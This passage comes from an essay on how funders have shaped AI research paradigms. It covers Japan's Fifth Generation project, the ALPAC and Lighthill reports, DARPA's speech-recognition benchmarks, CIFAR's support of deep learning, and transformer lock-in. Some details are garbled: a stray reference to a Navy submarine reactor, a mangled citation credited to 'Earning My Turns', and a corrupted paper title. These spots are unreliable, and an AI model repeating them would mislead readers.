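They also expected AI to need this help. In a conventional computer, a processor fetches everything it needs from memory through one narrow channel. Ringwood explains in *Metalogic machines* that people thought this slowed AI programs badly, because such programs use memory often and irregularly and do comparatively little arithmetic. Many processors with their own memories would avoid the bottleneck, but somebody had to find a way to program them.

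Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". It was supposed to connect AI applications with parallel hardware. Kowalski, in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, welcomed the choice for its value to databases and software specification as well as to AI. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, wrote in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that he also considered logic programming extremely well suited to human language.

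### The parallel language gives up search

ICOT started with Prolog but soon found that the language lacked concurrency, a way to express several activities that run at once and exchange messages. An operating system needs this because it has to respond to users, disks and other programs in an unpredictable order. Concurrency was difficult to combine with Prolog's backtracking, because if one process sends a message and then backtracks, every process that acted on the message may have to undo its work.

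While visiting ICOT, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro designed a language that avoided the problem by leaving out backtracking. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then produced Guarded Horn Clauses, a simpler language based on the same principle. It became the core of KL1, the project's main language.

These languages use committed choice. Each rule begins with a test called a guard. The system commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds and discards the alternatives. In the family example, suppose Aiko has two children, Ken and Mari, and only Mari has a child. Prolog would try Ken, find no child, then go back, try Mari and find her child. A committed-choice program that picked Ken would fail, unless the programmer had written extra code to check every child.

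Furukawa considered Ueda's invention the project's most important achievement because it let one group build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) is less favourable. It says that ICOT called KL1 a "kernel" language partly because it hoped to restore Prolog's search on top of it later, but never did, and that the language lost an essential part of its elegance and usefulness.

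### Eleven years of machines and software

The project had three stages, and a smaller follow-on project spread the results. The figures come from Kahaner and from Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*.

| Fiscal years | Budget (billion yen) | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | 8 | PSI, a workstation for logic programs |
| 1985–88 | 22 | KL1; Multi-PSI, a first parallel machine |
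| 1989–92 | about 25 | Five models of parallel inference machine (PIM) |
| 1993–94 | 2.6 | KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary computers |

MITI paid for all of it. The main project cost $417 million, according to the currency conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

ICOT had few permanent researchers. Computer companies lent it young engineers for a few years and then took them back. In fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project at subcontracting companies and software houses. Two years later it had 40 members and 50 subcontracted staff.

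Engineers designed the PIMs, down to their chips, to run KL1. ICOT also wrote their operating system, PIMOS, entirely in KL1, a serious test of whether the language could handle large practical programs. The applications included chip design, protein comparison, legal reasoning and the board game Go.

The most successful application was MGTP, a theorem prover. Such programs explore a branching tree of possible steps, and the work is hard to divide in advance because nobody can predict which branches will grow. MGTP assigned branches to processors as it ran, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. It later solved some open problems about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, found nearly proportional speed-ups in several other programs and noted that nobody could have taken them for granted.

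### The verdicts of 1992

In June 1992 ICOT presented its results at a large conference in Tokyo, and MITI announced that it would give the software away. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report that described the project as "fizzling to a close". The project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi complained that critics who had once called it reckless were now blaming it for failing to achieve such grand goals.

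The researchers ICOT invited to evaluate the project were kinder. Shapiro (1992) thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and that its applications proved that the approach was practical, but not that it was clearly better than the alternatives. He thought the people who needed the applications should have built them, rather than ICOT in an artificial setting. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed several of ICOT's claims but warned that the outside world still considered them unproven.

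Several of these evaluators had built their careers on logic programming or had worked with ICOT. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project in front of MITI's officials. But a committee that MITI organised reached a similar conclusion. It rated the results highly as research but judged that companies would not be able to sell them within a few years.

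Estimates of the machines' speed also varied. James Hendler, an American AI researcher who toured Japanese laboratories in late 1992, was impressed by how much ICOT had sped up logic programming. But he wrote in the Office of Naval Research's *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (1993) that he found a sustained 1.4 million LIPS more believable than the reported peaks of a billion.

### Why industry did not adopt it

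The most common explanation is that ordinary microprocessors overtook ICOT's special ones. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that one could criticise ICOT for naively trying to leapfrog a technology that got faster every year. Companies worldwide paid to improve general-purpose chips, while only one project paid to improve the PIM.

ICOT's own figures support this. Furukawa's forecasts imply that a PIM processor ran at about 0.2 million LIPS. In late 1993 ICOT released KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into the widely used language C. According to Uchida, it reached 3.7 million LIPS on a single-processor workstation from the American company DEC. The two figures may not come from the same test, but they suggest that one ordinary processor was about 18 times as fast as a PIM processor. ICOT's impressive speed-ups didn't show this gap because they compared many PIM processors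 with one PIM processor.

A special-purpose machine also loses its advantage quickly. If ordinary chips become four times as fast every three years, a tenfold lead lasts five years, which is hardly longer than it takes to design the machine and write software for it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker later called the dependence of research ideas on the available hardware a "hardware lottery".

The need for special hardware can't be the whole reason KL1 never became a common language, because KLIC let even a small personal computer run simple KL1 programs. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's free software, and dozens of universities were using KLIC for teaching. The trial was too short to be fair, since ICOT first released the parallel version in September 1994 and closed six months later. Still, if hardware had been the only obstacle, companies would probably have adopted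 KL1 once they could run it on their own machines.

Another explanation for KL1's limited use is that it gave up Prolog's search. Researchers elsewhere showed that this wasn't strictly necessary for parallel execution. A network of groups in Sweden, Britain and the United States built Aurora and MUSE, which supported all of Prolog and explored alternative branches in parallel. A group in Texas did the same for goals within a branch. These systems achieved real speed-ups, and two Prolog systems still in use, SICStus and Ciao, grew out of this work. But they did not make logic programming a common way to program parallel computers either. Keeping the search would probably have made KL1 more popular among Prolog programmers without bringing it into general use.

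The lack of a buyer mattered more. The US Navy needed the light-water reactor for its submarines, and its orders paid for years of improvements, but the PIM had no such customer. The Japanese manufacturers mostly contributed to the project by lending staff and doing subcontracted work, and *Report on FGCS Project*, by one of the 1992 evaluators, questions whether ICOT ever won their true support. Hitachi and Fujitsu had chosen to make IBM-compatible mainframes, and their customers had spent heavily on software for those machines. A KL1 machine could not run that software, so these customers had little reason to switch. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), another of Hewitt's papers, reports that the companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

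MITI had made a similar mistake before. From 1976 to 1981 it put ¥7.5 billion into a project to automate software production. The participants wrote their tools for PL/I, which seemed a neutral choice between the two most popular languages. Cusumano recounts that PL/I never caught on and that most of the tools were designed for a way of working that programmers were already abandoning. The teams nevertheless kept to their original plans.

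ICOT had also assumed that AI chiefly needed faster reasoning. A parallel machine can draw conclusions from a set of rules more quickly, but somebody has to write the rules. ICOT's legal reasoning system needed descriptions of statutes and past cases, which meant working closely with lawyers. Its biological database needed experts to describe hundreds of reactions. Uchida admitted the ultimate goal of the legal research was still very far away. Companies trying out expert systems had the same difficulty, and a Japanese government-backed computing organisation observed that these systems could not spread much further without reliable methods for developing them.

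Hendler also objected on technical grounds that logic programming was poorly suited to heavy numerical work and to handling very large collections of data, the tasks that massively parallel machines did best. He thought other researchers were building stronger links between AI and parallel computers at the same time.

Faster microprocessors are enough to explain why nobody bought a PIM. The lack of customers and the effort of supplying knowledge seem more important in explaining why KL1 did not spread on ordinary computers. ICOT correctly predicted that parallel computing would become essential to AI, but was wrong about which programs would need it.

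### The case for calling it research

Participants have argued that critics judged the project by the wrong standard. Ueda describes its technical goal as developing parallel inference technologies, and traces how the ideas behind KL1 evolved into constraint-based concurrency, in which processes communicate by adding to what is known about shared variables. For example, one process may wait to continue until another has established that a number is greater than ten.

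*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with speeding up work in several other countries, including substantial research on concurrent constraint languages. In ordinary constraint programming, a user states the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for one. For example, the user might ask for an exam timetable in which no two exams in the same room overlap. CHIP, the most influential early system for such problems, came from a European research centre that computer companies had founded in response to the Japanese project.

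The line of research that began at ICOT has continued for over forty years. In *GLP* (2026), Shapiro presents a new concurrent logic programming language for AI and cites his 1983 report on the project.

Training researchers may have mattered more to Japan than the programming languages did. ICOT brought together engineers from competing companies who would otherwise rarely have met, gave them email and encouraged them to publish abroad. About 30 of the project's researchers moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993. Tick, who had spent a year at ICOT, considered this a subtler success that most foreign observers had missed. Hendler was surprised to find that industrial researchers in Japan often knew more about one another's work than university researchers did, and several told him they had met through ICOT.

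These were real benefits, but MITI could have obtained many of them without committing to one language. The record also doesn't quite support the claim that the project was only research. Shapiro reported in 1982 that the ultimate goal was complete systems for the main computer applications of the following decade, and ICOT proposed logical inference as the central function of future knowledge processing. The project can count as a successful research programme even though it failed in its attempt to establish a dominant design.

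### What other governments bought in reply

The Japanese announcement alarmed Western governments and companies. American firms founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas to do joint research. DARPA, formerly ARPA, started the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain started the Alvey programme the same year, with about £350 million over five years, some £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. The European Community set up the ESPRIT programme.

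Bibel's *Evaluation Report* treats all of these except Strategic Computing, which it does not name, as a direct consequence of the Fifth Generation project. That probably overstates the project's influence, since each had supporters who wanted more money for computing anyway and found the Japanese threat useful. But the project very likely affected the timing and size of the budgets.

None of the Western programmes copied Japan's bet on one language. Strategic Computing organised its work around military applications, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. It also paid for chip manufacturing and several competing kinds of parallel computer, including the Connection Machine, which had thousands of very simple processors. The programme did not deliver the general machine intelligence its early plans implied, but its vehicles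 could eventually follow roads. In the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which took part in the vehicle work, steered a van with a neural network, a system that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Because the funder had asked for a vehicle rather than a programming language, researchers could try a different paradigm when it looked promising.

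Alvey divided its money among chip technology, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the ways people interact with computers. It paid companies and universities to work together on research that was not yet close to producing a product. Its official evaluators found that it had strengthened ties between companies and universities but had not made the British industry more competitive.

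The project's longest-lasting results were administrative. MITI had intended to change how computers work, but it had more effect on how its rivals funded research. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* points to new laws that let competing companies do early-stage research together, and to ESPRIT, whose successors are today's European research framework programmes.

### Whether the project changed the dominant paradigm

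Intent is the only one of the four conditions for deliberate steering that the project clearly meets. Its ¥54 billion in funding was large for academic research in logic programming but small compared with what the world's computer industry was spending on conventional machines. The project clearly fails the persistence condition, since KL1 and its hardware did not outlast their funding in any important market.

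Symbolic reasoning was already the dominant paradigm in AI in 1982, so MITI did not have to establish it. Logic programming was one approach within that paradigm, and its main rival was Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Prolog had been spreading through leading AI departments since about 1976, before the project existed. But Furukawa recalled that nobody in Japan had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project, so ICOT created most of the Japanese field. For perhaps ten years, it made logic programming a leading approach in Japanese computer science. There is no good evidence that it did so anywhere else, and Lisp remained the usual choice in the United States.

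A more serious charge is that the project held Japan back in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Japan was strong in this field. Kunihiko Fukushima had published the neocognitron, a forerunner of modern image-recognition networks, in 1980, and Shun'ichi Amari was developing the mathematics of learning in Tokyo. ICOT funded neither line of work. Ringwood remarked that people were proposing neural machines as the Sixth Generation before the Fifth was properly under way, but he objected that nobody could explain how such a machine reached its answers.

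The project may have drawn some people away from neural networks. At its peak it employed almost 600 researchers and engineers, and its plan committed MITI's largest AI budget for a decade. Interest in neural networks revived around 1986, when better training methods became widely known, so ICOT could in principle have moved some money to them for the remaining six years. But most of the project's staff were computer engineers on loan from companies, and without ICOT they would more likely have worked on conventional computers than on neural networks. Fukushima and Amari also continued their neural network research without ICOT's help.

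MITI's successor programme, Real World Computing, provides some evidence of what more money might have achieved. It began in 1992 with a planned budget of ¥70 billion over ten years, more than the Fifth Generation had cost. It aimed to imitate the brain's intuitive abilities, such as recognising gestures and understanding hesitant speech. Its research covered neural networks, genetic algorithms (which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection), robots, optical connections and massively parallel machines. The Office of Naval Research's bulletin carries an account of the programme from the magazine Nikkei Computer.

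MITI changed its method as well as its subject. Nikkei Computer compared earlier national projects to climbing Mount Fuji, which has one summit, and the new one to climbing the Eight Peaks, a range in central Japan. Many groups would work in parallel on competing principles, and the managers would narrow the selection later. The partnership had five groups at a central laboratory in Tsukuba and 32 more at member organisations. Up to a third of the budget was for cooperation with outsiders, including universities and foreign institutes. Takemochi Ishii, who had chaired the planning committee, thought the age of building a single machine as a national project was over.

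The new programme therefore gave neural networks official support in the 1990s, but they didn't become the dominant paradigm until the 2010s, and Japan wasn't the leader when they did. Neural networks were only one of the programme's many subjects, and its best-known software, SCore, linked large numbers of ordinary personal computers into one parallel machine. Researchers everywhere also still lacked the data and computing power that later made large networks work. The programme's experience suggests that moving ICOT's money to neural networks in 1986 would have trained more specialists but probably wouldn't have brought deep learning forward by much.

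## Choosing the test and not the design: how funders changed AI research

MITI told its researchers which kind of programming to use. British and American funders of AI have seldom gone that far, but twice they cut much of a field's funding after a critical report. In the second half of the 1980s, DARPA resumed funding speech recognition research on the condition that every team take the same test. Teams could use any method, and within a few years most were using the same one.

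### Two reports that cut funding

American agencies spent heavily on machine translation in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1964 the lack of progress worried them, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much.

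In *ALPAC* (1996), the historian John Hutchins estimates that machine translation lost substantial American funding for some twenty years, and recalls that an interest in the subject became almost shameful. In *Machine Translation*, he puts the loss at a decade, followed by a revival in the 1980s. DARPA started its own translation programme only in 1991.

The report still recommended tools to help human translators, and Earning My Turns' *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) points out that the report was much more positive about using computers to study language. A few working systems survived, including one at Euratom's centre in Italy.

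Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to survey AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from researchers. Lighthill approved of work on automation and of computer models of the brain, but dismissed the work meant to connect them, chiefly the building of general-purpose robots. He also stressed the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must search multiply with every step. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead.

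Agar (2020) found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction, although his report appeared to be independent (*What is science for?*). The council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill charged for 39 days' work, and Donald Michie, who led the robot research at Edinburgh, complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had been too hasty.

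British AI shrank but didn't disappear in the decade or so before the Alvey programme brought new money. Researchers at Edinburgh wrote the first Prolog compiler in 1977, and Lighthill later maintained that the reorganisation after his report helped the university's AI work flourish.

Neither report moved money from one approach to a rival. Symbolic methods remained dominant in the smaller field. But the cuts may have made it easier to change methods later, because fewer people had built careers on the old ones by the time funding returned.

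### Scoring every team on the same speech

In a 1969 letter, Pierce also attacked speech recognition, comparing its attraction for investors to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. DARPA still paid for a five-year speech project in the early 1970s, then stopped funding speech research for about ten years.

DARPA also had trouble judging the AI research it funded. Managers in its Strategic Computing programme often lacked the expertise to assess the work, according to an official history cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). One manager relied on clues such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during researchers' talks.

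In 1985 a DARPA programme manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition that would show directly what the agency was getting for its money. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised it. (Other accounts credit Wayne with the idea as well.) Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes how the tests worked:

1. The company BBN wrote 2,800 sentences, mostly questions and commands about naval ships, with a vocabulary of 991 words. Texas Instruments recorded people reading them.
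2. Teams used some of the recordings to develop their systems. The National Bureau of Standards, a neutral government body now called NIST, set others aside.
3. Before each meeting, the bureau told the teams which unused recordings to process.
4. A standard program compared each system's output with the correct text and counted the errors.
5. The teams met to report their scores and explain their methods.

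The main measure was the word error rate,

(S + D + I)/N.

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct text. Suppose the speaker says "show all the ships near the northern port" and the system prints "show all ships near to the southern port". It left out "the", added "to" and replaced "northern", making three errors in eight words, a rate of 37.5%.

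Teams ran their systems both with and without a grammar, which in this case was a list of the words that could follow each word. One such list reduced the typical choice for the next word from 991 possibilities to about 60. Pallett gives figures that a researcher named Hunt took as typical of the tests in October 1987:

| Per 100 words spoken | Best results | Results without a grammar |
|---|---|---|
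| Correct | 96 | 20 |
| Replaced | 2.5 | 78 |
| Left out | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Added | 2.5 | 75 |
| Word error rate | 6.5% | 154.5% |

Hunt also found that the scoring program underestimated the error rates of bad systems. It chose the alignment with the fewest errors, so it sometimes counted words as correct when they matched only by chance. In a simulation, it scored a system with a true error rate of 181% at about 154%. The difference was tiny for good systems.

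According to Koch and Peterson, the first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical one from BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively the following year, when five more teams took part.

Pallett's record makes the first result less impressive. In March 1987 BBN's system recognised four speakers whose voices it had already learned, while Carnegie Mellon's ANGEL had to recognise ten strangers, which is much harder. The two systems also processed different sentences. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reported an error rate of 1.4% with one grammar, but BBN had trained the system on 28 minutes of speech from each speaker. The bureau did not give both kinds of system the same 300 sentences until June 1988.

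Carnegie Mellon's change of method is better evidence. By April 1988 it had reported results for SPHINX, a statistical system that could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on. The records of the October 1989 test, which the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes, include output from SPHINX rather than ANGEL. The test probably helped the university decide which of the two systems to keep developing, but it was not the reason for building SPHINX, which must have been well under way before the first results came in.

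### Why the test favoured statistics

The winning systems used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a word as a series of hidden states, roughly corresponding to parts of its sounds. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and a probability of moving to the next state. Training adjusts these numbers until the model makes the recorded sentences as probable as possible. To recognise a new sentence, the system looks for the words W that maximise

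P(sound | W) × P(W).

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. For example, suppose the sound fits "chips" slightly better than "ships", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. If "ships" has a 2% chance of coming next in a naval command and "chips" has a 0.1% chance, the products are 0.006 for "ships" and 0.0004 for "chips". The system chooses "ships" because it is 15 times as likely.

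In a rule-based system, an expert has to work out why each error happened and write a rule that prevents it without causing new ones. A statistical system can improve just by training on more recordings, which DARPA was now supplying to everyone. According to a BBN scientist interviewed by Koch and Peterson, linguists had earlier dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too weak and digital data too scarce to train them. Automatic scoring also made it easy to try many small changes, and researchers who had resented being tested twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

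The word error rate also did not measure how well a system explained language, which the older rule-based systems did best because they drew on theories of how language works. It gave mistakes in "the" and "not" equal weight, although only a mistake in "not" is likely to reverse the meaning of an order.

In machine translation, the choice of measure could change which system came out ahead. When DARPA evaluated translation systems in the early 1990s, human judges rated IBM's statistical system as more fluent than Systran, an established rule-based one, but less faithful to the original meaning.

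DARPA did not use the speech test to reward a single winner. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* lists ten groups funded for spoken language in 1991, and AT&T took part without DARPA funding. The agency wanted measurable progress, and there is no sign that it set out to promote hidden Markov models. The test therefore fails the intent condition for steering a design, although DARPA did intend to change how researchers worked.

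Statistical methods also probably did not need DARPA's test. James and Janet Baker had built DRAGON, a speech system based on hidden Markov models, in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. IBM had developed statistical speech recognition through the 1970s with its own money. DARPA's earlier speech project had a performance target, recognising 1,000 words by 1976, and a system called HARPY met it. But the teams worked on different tasks, so their results were hard to compare, and DARPA did not continue the funding. The later tests probably brought the shift to statistical methods forward by some years, mainly by making the advantage of these methods difficult to deny.

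### From speech contests to deep learning

Koch and Peterson argue that this way of judging research, which they call benchmarking, created the conditions for deep learning. A benchmark consists of a task, a shared dataset and a score. The practice spread from speech to language and computer vision, and a good score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences.

Their evidence comes partly from 45 interviews, including some with the officials who introduced the tests. They also searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences for keywords related to five approaches, to estimate how quickly researchers were publishing on each. The rate for neural networks began rising sharply in 2013. The rate for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field fell.

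The turning point was a 2012 contest to identify objects in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for its best rival. Koch and Peterson stress that little of its design was new. AlexNet closely resembled a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics cards made for video games.

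The benchmark mattered because it made specialists take an unfashionable method seriously. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers had considered deep networks inelegant and impractical to compute, and did not expect the change. Without a shared contest, AlexNet's makers would have had to persuade those researchers through ordinary peer review.

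But benchmarks had existed for 25 years by then without making neural networks dominant. Several families of methods were popular in turn during the 1990s and 2000s, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that each was reasonably competitive on accuracy. The difference around 2012 was the supply of data and computing power. Benchmarking can explain why the field moved so quickly once neural networks pulled ahead, but not why they pulled ahead.

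The practice also had sources outside DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a widely used collection of test data that David Aha started as a graduate student. In another interview study, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), many language researchers dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after statistical methods had begun to displace rules. Some thought the new methods had led to benchmarks, which would reverse Koch and Peterson's order of cause and effect, at least in that field. Others thought a much larger community needed a new way to track progress.

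Koch and Peterson also see serious drawbacks. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is a small change to the leading method. They call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop. Large networks are hard to explain, use a lot of electricity and need so much data that companies have collected it in ways that violate privacy and copyright. The expense has also shifted control of research from governments and universities to a few companies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats many of these concerns.

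Most of these drawbacks come from scoring accuracy alone, and a funder could score something else. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one system reaches 95% accuracy with a million examples and another reaches 94% with 10,000. The plot shows that the second learns far more from each example, while a table of final scores only ranks it second. Koch and Peterson found that such tables have largely replaced the plots.

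In their account, the field progressed fastest after it gave up much of its freedom to choose its own problems. They do not conclude that this bargain was bad, and they think no one can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge.

### A small Canadian programme

One funder did back neural networks directly while they were out of fashion. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning. The programme paid for regular meetings and some research. Hinton's group later built AlexNet.

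If such a programme cost C$500,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would have spent about C$4 million by 2012, around a hundredth of the cost of the Fifth Generation project. Its annual budget would support ten students or junior researchers at C$50,000 each. Ten people would be a small addition to one country's science, but they could have been a large share of the people in the world seriously working on deep networks at the time.

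Money on this scale could make a difference because the decisive experiment was cheap. Training AlexNet took about a week on two consumer graphics cards. The field lacked people who still knew how to make deep networks work, because training them took a lot of trial and error. A programme that kept such people in contact and attracted students could preserve that knowledge until the hardware was fast enough.

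Without CIFAR, deep learning would probably have arrived later, and a delay of one to three years seems plausible. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun already had university posts and other grants. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside the programme, was also training networks on graphics cards and won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. The delay could have been longer if the Canadian meetings did more to keep the field together than the other groups' successes suggest.

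CIFAR came closer than DARPA to deliberately backing the paradigm that won. But its programme was about how brains and machines perceive the world, and its founders did not plan to take over the AI industry.

### Whether growing computation would have won anyway

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a simpler explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. But as computation gets cheaper, search and learning, the two general methods that can use more of it, overtake that approach. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

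If this is right, funders can affect when a method wins but not which method wins. In an invented example, a hand-built system has an error rate of 20%, which falls by a twentieth each year. A learning system starts at 40%, but cheaper computing cuts its error rate by a fifth each year. The two rates are equal after about four years. If nobody compares the systems until the eighth year, the field finds out four years late, but the learning system still wins, with an error rate of about 7% against 13%.

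The example assumes that the learning system keeps improving while it is behind, but a funder who sees only the 40% may refuse to pay for that work. The same danger appears in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where researchers join whichever technology is already ahead. Programmes like CIFAR's matter most while the learning system is behind, before the methods are close enough for tests to have their greatest effect.

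Sutton's examples also come from fields where people already agreed on what counted as winning. Chess and Go have winners by definition. The speech example is DARPA's contest of the 1970s, so it can't show what would have happened without a funder's test. It is also not a pure case, because HARPY combined ideas from DRAGON with a good deal of hand-written knowledge about pronunciation and grammar. A score that measures only accuracy ignores how much computation a method uses, which favors methods that use a lot of it. If the score had included the cost of electricity or the ability to explain an answer, more computation might not have been enough to win.

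Fields that adopted shared tests long before they had enough data or computing power can help separate the two explanations. Biologists have held a blind contest in predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994, but Google DeepMind's neural networks transformed the results only from 2018. The test alone did not create a preference for neural networks, which supports Sutton. Koch and Peterson also describe a 2017 contest to predict the life outcomes of children in vulnerable families, where machine learning could not overcome the sparse data.

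The opposite case, a field with plenty of data and computing power but no agreed score, would be more informative. If learning methods took over such fields as quickly as similar ones with benchmarks, the tests cannot have mattered much. If they took over years later, the delay would measure the tests' influence. Koch and Peterson's publication data can't settle this, because nearly all the conferences they studied had adopted benchmarks by the time deep learning arrived.

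A funder could also run an experiment by holding two contests on the same task and limiting data or computation in only one of them. If different methods won, that would show that the choice of test can change the result. BabyLM, a language-modelling contest, has come close to this since 2023 by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, far less than commercial systems use. Transformers, the type of neural network behind those systems, have still done best. This favours Sutton's view that such methods are simply better, but the contest began a decade after most researchers had stopped working on the alternatives, so few serious rivals were left to enter.

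## Whether AI architectures can still be steered

A government or charity that wanted to replace the transformer with a different AI architecture would have to overcome a large lead. The precedents suggest that it could if three premises hold:

1. AI architectures have increasing returns to adoption, so a temporary push can have a lasting effect.
2. The contest is still open, since displacing a leader costs much more once its lead has grown.
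3. The government or funder can push hard enough to change what companies build.

### What keeps the transformer ahead

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The transformer's central component, attention, compares each token with every earlier one to find those that matter. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model must keep data about every earlier token in memory. Researchers have proposed cheaper replacements for years, but a replacement has to compete with everything people have built around transformers:

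- Chips: graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are very fast at multiplying large matrices, which is most of a transformer's work.
- Software: programmers have written highly efficient routines, called kernels, for running attention on these chips.
- Data: companies have chosen training examples that work well for transformers, and transformers wrote many of them.
- Staff: thousands of engineers know how transformers fail and how to fix them.
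- Tuning experience: laboratories have worked out the settings and training stages that suit transformers.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model that trains efficiently on existing chips attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment. Its dominance can eventually look inevitable, even though it is partly due to convenience.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software mattered too. AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, which suited symbolic reasoning, while neural network researchers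 mostly had to write their own low-level code.

Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and adds that a chip is worth making only if people will use it for more than three years. The investment has since grown, and *Coco* (2026) reports that a generation of data-centre chips now requires committing billions of dollars years before anyone installs it. Designers therefore prefer to build for models that already have users. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) counts the consolidation around transformers as an advantage because it gives designers a stable target.

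Hooker cites the capsule network, a design for recognising images, as a recent loser. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, and Hooker accepts that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI ran a better test. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent layers in place of three-quarters of its attention layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens.

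Much of this advantage disappeared because the software was immature. To get reliable answers, the team had to turn off some of the optimisations in a popular program for running models. With those off, at a length of about 4,000 tokens, the hybrid generated 1,425 tokens per second, compared with 2,164 for the transformer. With them on, the hybrid generated 3,023.

The work other people have put into a design's software can determine whether it is cheaper than the transformer. Suppose the transformer costs T to train and G to generate text with. With the slow software, the hybrid costs about 0.51T + 1.52G, which is cheaper only if G is less than about 0.94T, so a company that spends more on generation than on training would reject it. With the fast software, the hybrid costs about 0.51T + 0.72G and is always cheaper.

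Tuning experience also favored the transformer. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid using stages designed for the transformer. The hybrid ended up with better general knowledge but scored 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 20.4 for the transformer. They expect that data chosen for the hybrid would narrow the gap.

AI architectures do have increasing returns, but the hybrid's handicap was modest. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter article by a member of the team, called the open-source tools for new architectures "horrific" but predicted that the main problems would take only three to six months to fix. Later fixes recovered much of the lost speed. The hybrid could use the same chips and staff and most of the same data, much as battery makers could put a new cathode into existing cell designs. An architecture that needed different chips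 would start much further behind.

### Hybrids have spread without a public push

Many companies have already made the change that the Allen Institute tested. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 language models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fifteen combine attention with recurrent or similar "linear attention" layers, and another seven use other recurrent layers. Only one of these 22, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, has no attention at all. The collection is not a random sample, and because it includes models as old as GPT-2, it probably understates how common hybrids are among new releases.

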